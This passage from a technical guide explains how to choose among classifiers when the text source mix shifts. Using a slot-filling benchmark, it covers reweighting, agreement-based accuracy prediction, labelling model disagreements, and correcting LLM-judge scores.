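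*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) gives held-out sources a fairer test by combining them with pooled validation. The rule keeps the 16 best of 64 settings by pooled validation, then picks the one with the highest score on held-out sources after subtracting a penalty for uneven results. Zaveri developed the rule on two image collections and fixed it before testing it on two others, with 14 target domains in all. For all 14 targets, the chosen setting had a better held-out score than the pooled choice, as intended. But the rule gained only 0.1 points over pooled validation on the targets themselves (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0), doing better on five and worse on nine.

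An earlier version of the idea gave extra weight to the worst held-out source. On product reviews, the only text data in the study, it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

Both studies mostly compare settings of one kind of model, and new text is likely to affect those settings in similar ways. Testing on held-out sources might be more informative for models as different as a phrase matcher and a CNN. But each test model trains on one source fewer than the final model will, a drawback Zaveri also points out. The slot-filling benchmark has only two genre categories, so holding one out leaves a single genre to train on. It would be a mistake to choose the best model by this test, but it can reveal a model that does very badly on unfamiliar text.

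### Reweighting to the expected mix

If developers know roughly what the new corpus will contain, they can make the old examples count in the same proportions. Suppose that a share *p*ₛ of the old examples comes from source *s*, and that the expected share is *q*ₛ. Importance weighting gives every old example from that source the weight

*w* = *q*ₛ/*p*ₛ.

The estimated accuracy on the new corpus is the total weight of the correctly decided examples divided by the number of examples. The F1 estimate uses three totals, the weights of the right, wrong and missed answers. This is the calculation used for the crossing share, applied to individual examples.

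Finding *q*ₛ requires no labels, only a count of the new documents by source, although each source's share of the candidates that reach the classifier would be better. The calculation assumes that each model behaves within every source as it did before. It also provides no evidence about a source missing from the old data.

Reweighting can be very expensive in precision. The shares of documents in the old and new slot-filling collections give these weights:

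| | Old share | New share | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 47.65% | 18.19% | 0.38 |
| Web pages | 47.63% | 0% | 0 |
| Discussion forums | 4.72% | 81.81% | 17.3 |

The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) credits to Kish (1965):

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

With 10,000 old examples, the reweighted score would be roughly as precise as an ordinary score on 700, or about 7% as many, because 472 forum examples carry 82% of the weight. For a model with 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error would grow from 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points.

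These figures use shares of the document collections for illustration because the benchmark's own forum share is unknown. The loss may be much smaller for the examples that matter. If all non-news text behaved alike, moving from a non-news share of 26.6% in the 2014 examples to 48% among the judged answers of 2015 would leave an effective size of 81%. Starting from the 12.5% share in the 2012–13 examples would leave 46%.

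Recent evaluations of language models also use effective sample size as a warning. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reweights examples to compare models fairly and flags any comparison whose effective size is below half the original. Only five of its 120 comparisons fell below that threshold. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also reports the heaviest example's share of the total weight. A slot-filling comparison with an effective size of 7% of the original would fall well below the one-half threshold.

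Developers can also use the weights while tuning. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, modify ordinary cross-validation by multiplying each test error by the ratio of the new density to the old density at that input:

weighted error = average of [*p*new(*x*)/*p*old(*x*)] × error(*x*).

They prove that this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error on new data, for any model and any error measure that averages over examples. The proof assumes covariate shift and a known, finite ratio. If the source shares change but the text within each source stays the same, the ratio reduces to *q*ₛ/*p*ₛ.

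An unbiased estimate can still pick the wrong model if it is noisy, as Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge. They tested the method on 14 sets of brain signals that drifted between sessions, where a program had to tell two intended movements apart. Weighted cross-validation led to fewer errors than ordinary cross-validation on three of the sets and to more errors on none. The three gains were 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on 112 test examples each, which is at most one or two decisions. The gains were clearer in simulations with a known, large shift, where the error rate was 10.8% with weighting, 13.2% without it, and 9.0% for the best possible choice.

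Sugiyama and colleagues also describe weakening the training weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. The same compromise works for evaluation. Taking the square root of the weights in the table raises the effective size from 7% to 24%, but the score then applies to a corpus with 60% news and 40% forum text. Developers who use weaker weights should state which mix they evaluated.

### Choosing over a range of mixes

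The expected mix is itself a guess, so it is safer to compare the models over several. Take models A and B from the earlier example, with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.74 on news and 0.50 and 0.60 on forums, and add a model C with 0.78 and 0.57. Suppose the developers expect a forum share between 20% and 80%:

| | 20% forum text | 50% forum text | 80% forum text | Largest shortfall from the best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
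| Model A | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.560 | 0.068 |
| Model B | 0.712 | 0.670 | 0.628 | 0.028 |
| Model C | 0.738 | 0.675 | 0.612 | 0.016 |

Model C has the best average accuracy if every share of forum text in the range is equally likely. Model B has the best worst case, 0.628. But all three models are weakest on forums, so choosing by worst-case accuracy means choosing the best model for the mix with the most forum text. A model's largest shortfall from the best available model is often a better guide to how much accuracy a wrong guess about the mix would lose, and Model C's is the smallest. A model that is more accurate than another at both ends of the range is also more accurate everywhere in between, but this isn't always true of F1, so developers using F1 have to check the middle too.

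Worst-case rules are also less reliable when scores are noisy, because the lowest of several noisy scores is often low by chance. That may be one reason Zaveri's extra weight on the worst source did not help.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies worst-case selection to groups of users instead of sources of text. On LMArena, Gemini 2.0 Flash was much more popular in non-English groups than the generally stronger Opus 4 Thinking. The method assigns each model a probability of being used instead of naming one winner. With stronger protection for the worst-served groups, it moved probability from the overall leader to a small set of models with different strengths. On votes held back for testing, this improved results for the worst-served groups and modestly worsened them for the best-served ones.

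### Setting thresholds separately

Comparing models at their old thresholds mixes up how well each model ranks the candidates with where its developers set the threshold. It is better to tune every model's threshold on one part of the reweighted data and compare the models on another. The threshold for actual use is a separate decision, and it may need to change even if the choice of model doesn't.

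*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) evaluates models that predict clicks on advertisements, using both randomly held-out data and data from the following day. In one of its two periods, a logistic regression model got almost the same score for ordering the ads in both tests, but its calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual click rates, was about half as large in the random test as in the next-day test. The two neural networks showed no such difference between the tests in that period, so the effect depends on the model. Good ordering on old data is therefore not enough to justify keeping a threshold, which relies on the predicted probabilities themselves.

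Source weights don't correct for a change in how often candidates are true. If only that frequency changes, developers can adjust the model's probabilities by multiplying their odds by a constant. Suppose one candidate in five is true in the old data and one in fifty in the new. A candidate that scored 0.5 then has only about an 8% chance of being true. The best threshold for F1 also changes, because it equals half the F1 it achieves. If F1 falls from 0.70 to 0.30, the threshold falls from a 35% chance to 15%. But a 15% chance in the new data corresponds to a score of 0.68 on the model's old scale, so the threshold on that scale nearly doubles, from 0.35 to 0.68. Without new labels the true frequency is unknown, so developers should try several values and avoid thresholds that work for only one of them.

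Setting a separate threshold for each relation takes far more data than choosing one model. In the slot-filling benchmark, the number of true examples per relation and year ranges from 0 to 581. If the effective sample size is 7% of the actual size, even 581 examples would be equivalent to about 41. For rare relations, sharing one threshold across a group of similar relations is probably safer than setting one for each.

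### Combining models as a hedge

When old data can't settle which model is better, a developer can use more than one. The 2016 study is a good test of this, because Adel and colleagues set the combination's weights on 2012–13 examples and scored it on 2014. Their published scores make it possible to compare the combination with other strategies:

| Strategy | Macro F1 on 2014 |
| --- | --- |
| CNN for every relation | 0.46 |
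| SVM for every relation | 0.48 |
| For each relation, the single model that did best in 2012–13 | 0.50 |
| Weighted combination | 0.53 |
| For each relation, the single model that did best in 2014 | 0.55 |

(The single models are the phrase matcher, the SVM and the CNN. Where two tied in 2012–13, the third row uses the average of their 2014 scores.)

The combination scored within about two points of a choice that could only have been made in hindsight. Its advantage over the best single model fell only from six points on the development years to five on 2014. But on 12 of the 24 relations, at least one of its component models did better alone. For causes of death, the combination scored 0.31 and the CNN 0.52, because the SVM had done better on the old data. For spouses, the combination scored 0.57, the SVM 0.32 and the CNN 0.30, because the combination still included the phrase matcher,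 which was the weakest of the three in 2012–13 but did well in 2014.

Combining models also helped on the 2015 corpus. Adding a binary CNN to the phrase matcher and binary SVMs raised micro F1 on first-step questions from 27.57 to 29.91. Adding a multi-class CNN to the weak multi-class SVM raised micro F1 from 16.33 to 30.04. But Adel and Schütze found no additional gain from combining binary SVMs with multi-class CNNs, so mixing more kinds of model is not always better.

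If the source of each document is known, a simpler hedge is to use model A on news and model B on forums. In the example above, this would give an accuracy of 0.70 at a forum share of 50%, compared with 0.675 for the best single model, and no change in the mix would make either model alone more accurate. This relies on the old data having ranked the models correctly within each source. If model B's lead on forums is small and was measured on only a few hundred posts, averaging the two models' scores may be safer.

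### When to keep several candidates

A reasonable rule is to discard a model only if the same rival beats it by more than the margin of error at every plausible mix and also scores higher on the most recent of the old data. If only one model remains, the developers can name it the winner. Otherwise, they should keep all the remaining models.

The margin should come from resampling the old examples with their weights, keeping examples from the same document together. If the developers train the models themselves, the margin should also account for variation between training runs. In Zaveri's experiments, the difference between two settings changed sign from one run to another on 11 of 14 targets, so a lead from a single run can easily be due to chance.

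With a margin of two points, all three models in the example remain candidates when the share of forum text can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. If the developers can narrow that range to 50% to 80%, model C beats model A by at least 2.5 points throughout, so they can drop A but not B or C.

The rule protects against a change in the mix and against sampling error, but not against new text that differs from every old source. In the capsule endoscopy study by Hanson and Jha, a shortlist of the top three models on the source data would have left out the best model on the Delhi images and the second-best on the German ones. When the new text is very unfamiliar, it makes sense to keep at least one competent model of a different kind, even if it scores lower on all the old data.

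Keeping several models takes time and money, and isn't always worthwhile. In the eight tasks where Zaveri measured every setting on the target, the one selected using pooled validation was on average 0.9 points below the best, while the best was 2.8 to 9.5 points above the middle of the field. If the surviving models are within about a point of each other at every plausible mix, the developers can reasonably take the fastest or cheapest. If one model leads by several points at one end of the range and another leads by several points at the other end, a few labels from the new corpus will help more than further analysis of the old ones.

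## Using unlabelled text and a few new labels

Developers can usually access a new corpus long before anyone has labelled it. They can run every candidate model on it and see where the models' answers differ. Under some conditions, these comparisons show whether the old ranking is likely to hold. They also show which examples are worth labelling, and a few hundred well-chosen labels can be as informative as several thousand random ones.

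### Predicting accuracy from agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement between neural networks often changes from old to new data in the same way as their accuracy. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so they use it to predict accuracy:

1. Run every model on the labelled old examples and record its accuracy.
2. For each pair of models, measure how often the two give the same answer, once on the old data and once on the new.
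3. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a straight line that predicts new agreement from old agreement.
4. Check how closely the pairs follow the line. Baek and colleagues call an *R*² of at least 0.95 strong.
5. If the line is strong, apply it to each model's old accuracy to predict its new accuracy.

Suppose the line is new probit = 0.8 × old probit − 0.25. A model with 90% accuracy on the old data has a probit of 1.28. The line predicts a probit of 0.775 on the new data, which is an accuracy of 78%.

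A line with a positive slope keeps the models in their old order, so this basic version can't predict which models will change places. Step 4 is the most useful part for choosing a model, because a weak linear fit means the old ranking may not hold.

A second version, ALine-D, can change the order. It needs at least three models, and it also uses each pair's distance from the line. Write *e* for how far a pair's new agreement lies above the line. With models A, B and C, the prediction for A is then

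new probit of A = line's prediction + *e*(A,B) + *e*(A,C) − *e*(B,C).

A model that agrees with the others less than expected gets a lower estimate. This is usually sensible, since an answer that no other model gives is often wrong. But if only A handles forum spelling correctly while B and C make the same mistakes, the formula gives the best model a lower estimate.

These are some of the results, with errors in percentage points. The comparison method, ATC, predicts accuracy from how confident a model is in its answers.

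| New data | *R*² of agreement | Average error, ALine-D | Average error, ATC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Later satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife cameras elsewhere | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tumour images from another hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The last row is the most encouraging for model selection, because developers could have found out without any new labels that accuracy at the old hospitals barely predicted accuracy at the new one. The predicted accuracies are less useful for ranking, because an average error of one or two points is too large to order close rivals unless most of the error is common to all the models.

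The slot-filling team could have applied the method only to its CNNs, because Baek and colleagues found that the agreement and accuracy lines match for neural networks but not for other kinds of model, such as SVMs and random forests. Agreement is also less informative when true answers are rare. If only one candidate in fifty is true, two classifiers that reject nearly everything agree almost all the time, whether or not they can recognise a founder.

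*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to language models. The researchers trained models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then predicted their F1 on questions about Reddit posts. The predictions were off by an average of 3.6% of the true value, compared with 9.2% for the best confidence-based method.

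But the method needs models that differ in particular ways. In a test with copies of a single base model, the error on Reddit was 3.5% when each copy started training with a different random output layer, and 9.6% when the copies differed only in the order of their training data. The method was also unreliable for models that had not been trained on the task, which rules out many current applications, where developers write a prompt for a ready-made model.

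### Models that share a misleading cue

Agreement is a good guide to accuracy only if models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90% of news sentences, with independent errors. They agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so on 82% of sentences. Now suppose that both rely on a cue that points to the wrong answer in 20% of forum sentences, and that they do as well as before on the rest:

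| | News | Forums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of each classifier | 90% | 72% |
| Agreement between them | 82% | 86% |

Agreement rises by 4 points while accuracy falls by 18, because the classifiers now make many of the same mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also warns about this problem with agreement scores and proposes using a separately trained general model as an outside check.

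Liang and colleagues tested this on the datasets with and without planted shortcuts described earlier. Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when there was no shortcut but was higher than accuracy when there was one, so a developer who relied on agreement would have overestimated how well the models worked. A new source mix is also most likely to reverse a ranking when the data contain a shortcut.

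The linearity check may catch some of these cases, since agreement followed a curve rather than a line when there was a shortcut. But a developer with five similar models sees only a short piece of the curve, which looks straight. A close linear fit is therefore better evidence when the models differ widely in quality and design.

### Recreating the change on old data

Another option is to make the old labelled data resemble the new data and score the models on the result. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that use tabular data, such as one that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service.

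Suppose subscribers' recorded listening time falls. They may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or a software fault may have replaced some listening times with zeros while subscribers remain as loyal as before. The new data can look the same in both cases. Reweighting the old records estimated the model's F1 with an error of 0.01 when behaviour had changed. When a fault was responsible, the error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed.

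Leest and colleagues therefore treat faults and changes in behaviour separately:

1. Use the system's logs to find out which faults occurred and how often.
2. Damage the old records in the same way and at the same rate.
3. Reweight the old records to match the new population, using only information that the faults left intact.
4. Run the model on the result and score it with the old labels.

On twelve datasets with missing values, the average error in F1 was 4.8 points under the assumption of no change, 4.0 with ordinary reweighting and 2.6 with the full method. The same set-up can estimate how much a repair would improve the score, by undoing one fault and scoring the model again. In one week of the music example, a failed link between two tables affected many records, but fixing it would have improved the score very little.

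These tests favoured the method, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the system had identified them. Even so, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in the eighth week, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled.

Leest and colleagues did not try the method on text, but it can also be applied to a pipeline. The slot-filling team could have removed capitals and full stops from old news sentences as often as forum users omit them, and swapped some names for nicknames. The old labels would still be correct, because the sentences would state the same facts. Running the whole pipeline on the altered text would show whether the binary CNN keeps its lead. The alterations would recreate the damage to sentence splitting and name recognition, but not the wordings that only forum users choose.

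### Reweighting questions to match known preferences

Sometimes developers already know how a few models compare on the new task, for instance because users have tried them. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, use such knowledge to reweight an existing benchmark. Each question gets a weight, and a model's score *s* is the weighted sum of its results. For every pair in which users prefer model *i* to model *j*, the method adds a penalty of

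log(1 + e^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))).

The penalty is close to zero when *i* is far ahead and grows when *j* leads. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. The reweighted benchmark can then rank models that no user has tried.

In the main test, Gutierrez and colleagues learned the weights from smaller models and ranked models with at least 70 billion parameters. They had no real users. Instead, reward models scored each language model's answers to a separate benchmark, and those scores set the target order. The table gives Spearman's ρ with that order:

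| Target preference (reward model) | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Learned weights helped a great deal in three of the four cases. In the second row, where the original benchmark was almost unrelated to the preference, the learned weights did little better than the single most relevant task.

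Few teams could use the method as it stands, because it took about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. Twenty well-chosen models would have been enough, but the researchers could identify them only in hindsight. With five known models and thousands of questions, a huge number of weightings reproduce the known order, and they can produce different ranks for a sixth model. A small team would probably do better to look for the one existing task that best matches what it knows.

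### Labelling only the disagreements

When two models give the same answer to a question, they are both right or both wrong, so only labels for the questions they answer differently can affect the gap between their accuracies.

Suppose that models A and B give different yes-or-no answers on 10% of forum sentences, and that A is one point more accurate. Out of 1,000 sentences, they differ on 100, and A is right on 55 of these and B on 45. If *d* is the rate of disagreement and *g* the gap, the number of random labels at which the 95% margin of error shrinks to the size of the gap is about

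1.96² × *d*/*g*² = 3.84 × 0.10/0.01² ≈ 3,800.

The two models agree on about 3,420 of the 3,800 sentences. An evaluator who runs both models on all of them and labels only the 380 or so disagreements learns as much about the gap between the models as one who labels every sentence.

These numbers set a margin of error, which is not the same as a high chance of finding the gap. If A's true lead is exactly one point, the measured lead will fall short of the one-point margin about half the time, and the evaluator will then be unable to name a winner. An 80% chance of detecting the lead takes about twice as many labels:

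| True gap | Random labels | Disagreements only | Disagreements only, 80% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 3,800 | 380 | 780 |
| 2 points | 960 | 95 | 190 |
| 3 points | 420 | 40 | 85 |

(All rows assume 10% disagreement.)

Labelling only the sentences on which models disagree saves the most work when the models are similar, which is also when old data can't separate them. The saving shrinks as models differ more, and at 50% disagreement it only halves the number of labels. Adding a third model takes relatively few extra labels. If each pair of three yes-or-no classifiers disagrees on 10% of sentences, comparing two of them requires labels for that 10%, and comparing all three requires labels for exactly 15%, the sentences on which at least one classifier differs from the others.

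The sentences must be a random sample of what the classifiers will receive in the pipeline. If many come from the same forum thread, their errors are probably related, and the true margin of error is wider than calculated. These labels also don't measure each model's accuracy, so a separate random sample is needed to decide whether to release the system.

F1 depends on more than the number of correct decisions. If two systems return the same number of answers, the one with more correct answers has the higher pooled F1, and the evaluator can tell which one that is from the cases where they disagree. If one system returns more answers, as happened on the 2015 second-step questions, the evaluator also needs a rough estimate of F1 to tell whether the extra answers help.

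### Checking a sample of each new system's answers

Precision is fairly cheap to estimate, because annotators can check a random sample of the answers a system returned. Recall is more expensive, because someone has to find the correct answers the system missed. Chaganty and colleagues reported that paying crowdworkers to verify one answer cost about $0.18, while finding one by annotating whole documents cost about $1.60. Annotating every document in a corpus of 90,000 would have cost at least $1.35 million.

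Their on-demand method checks new answers from each system as it arrives, which removes the pooling bias described earlier. It also reuses the labels from previous systems. Suppose systems A and B each return 1,000 answers, 500 of them shared, and annotators check 100 random answers from each. A also returned about 50 of the answers checked for B, so the labels on those answers are evidence about A too.

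Simply adding them to A's sample would give the shared answers too much influence. Importance weighting corrects for this:

| Checked answers | Number | Weight of each in A's precision | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From A's sample, also returned by B | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| From A's sample, returned only by A | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| From B's sample, also returned by A | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| From B's sample, returned only by B | 50 | 0 | 0 |

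The shared answers make up half of A's output and again have half of the total weight, 150 out of 300. The estimate is unbiased, and the shared half is now estimated from 100 labels instead of 50.

Chaganty and colleagues estimate recall by multiplying two shares. The first is the share of all true answers that at least one system found, which they estimate from a random set of fully annotated documents. The second is the share of those found answers that the system being evaluated returned, which they can estimate from the cheap labels. They therefore do the expensive annotation once and reuse it for every later system.

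In simulations on the 2015 competition data, reusing labels reduced the median 90% interval for precision from 0.14 to 0.06 and for recall from 0.14 to 0.08. The number of new labels needed per system also fell quickly as more systems joined. These intervals are still too wide to separate the slot-filling CNNs, whose first-step F1 scores mostly differed by less than half a point. For systems this close, it is a better use of money to label the outputs on which they disagree. At $0.18 each, 380 labels would cost about $70.

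Chaganty and colleagues also ran a real trial on the 2016 competition corpus. They spent about $2,000 on annotating 100 documents and then about $150 per system. The three systems came out in the same order as in the official evaluation:

| System | Official F1 | On-demand F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | 17.9 | 10.8 |
| Rules and a logistic classifier | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Rules, a logistic classifier and a neural network | 26.6 | 15.2 |

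Two rankings of three systems would match by chance one time in six, and the trial used only news articles. The trial shows that the method is affordable, but it provides no evidence about forum text.

### Correcting a model that labels answers

A language model can label far more answers than people can, but it makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with a small set of human labels. Let *q*₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *q*₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is *θ*, the judge will accept a share

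*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)

of all answers. Human labels give estimates of *q*₁ and *q*₀, and solving for the true accuracy gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

If the judge has the same error rates for every model and is better than guessing, its raw scores are wrong but its ranking is right. The ranking is at risk when one model's mistakes are more convincing than another's. Suppose that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both A and B, but 20% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's:

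| | True accuracy | Judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Applying the formula with error rates estimated separately for each model recovers 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B. Using the same pair of error rates for both models would leave B ahead.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works if the new texts contain more or fewer correct answers than the human-labelled set. But it assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets. A judge checked on news may accept more wrong answers on forums, where slang and missing context make them harder to spot. This makes the scores less accurate, and it can also change the order of the models if it happens more for one than for the others. At least some of the human labels should therefore come from the new corpus.

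More data of the old kind may not help. *OTROPE* (2026) used simulations to test methods that combine labels with the output of a fixed predictor. These methods improved little as the sample grew when the data had shifted in a way the predictor could not capture.

Several other papers also use a judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates them on a small human-labelled set and builds them into a statistical test that limits the risk of a false positive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its method that allows the judge's reliability to vary by type of output, which would suit a corpus with several sources.

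A corrected judge is not always better than using the human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers and can label unlimited text must be right at least 85% of the time to reduce the uncertainty at all. That is the threshold when the true accuracy is 50%, where the judge helps most. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

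### Whether judges keep the order of models

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judge models decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. People had already voted on the same comparisons. Kendall's τ between a judge's ranking and the human one ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. The median judge put about one pair of systems in six in the wrong order, and the worst judge about two in five.

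When two low-cost judges from different companies reached the same conclusion, it matched the human conclusion more often than a single judge's did, by 10 percentage points, but this gain came from filtering out the one bad judge. The judges also tended to disagree with the human votes on the same comparisons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent observers would be. Some of these disagreements may be due to voters' errors, since each comparison had only one vote.

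How much a ranking depends on the judge can vary with the measure. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, re-scored 11 models with two other judges. The scores on its main accuracy measure changed, but the ranking stayed much the same. The ranking by how many answerable questions each model got right was more sensitive to the judge.

Close models can be hard to rank even with a single judge. Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini score the same answers ten times and found that the uncertainty from its changing verdicts was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models. They advise reading such rankings as broad tiers. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports a similar limit for search engines. Its method generates small programs that label documents as relevant or not, then improves them using 16 human labels per topic. All the automatic methods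 in the comparison ranked the best systems less reliably than they ranked the full set of systems.

Choosing a judge by its benchmark score raises the same problem, because judges' rankings can also change from one benchmark to another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked judges on three benchmarks, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the top three on all of them. None of these studies held the judge and the models fixed and changed only the corpus, so they don't show whether a judge that orders models correctly on news would also do so on forum posts.

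A team can check this for its own models by giving the judge only the disagreements. In the earlier example, model A is right on 55% of its disagreements with model B. If the judge picks the right side 80% of the time whichever model is right, it will pick A on 53% of them. Because this lead is smaller, the team needs about 1,070 judge labels to match the 380 human ones, which may still be much cheaper.

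But suppose the judge is biased towards B's style, and errs on 30% of the disagreements where A is right and 10% of those where B is right. It will favour A on 43% of the disagreements, and more judge labels will make the team more confident in the wrong model. Human labels for 100 of the disagreements would probably expose the bias. On average, they would show that the judge wrongly rejected A 16 or 17 times and B 4 or 5 times.
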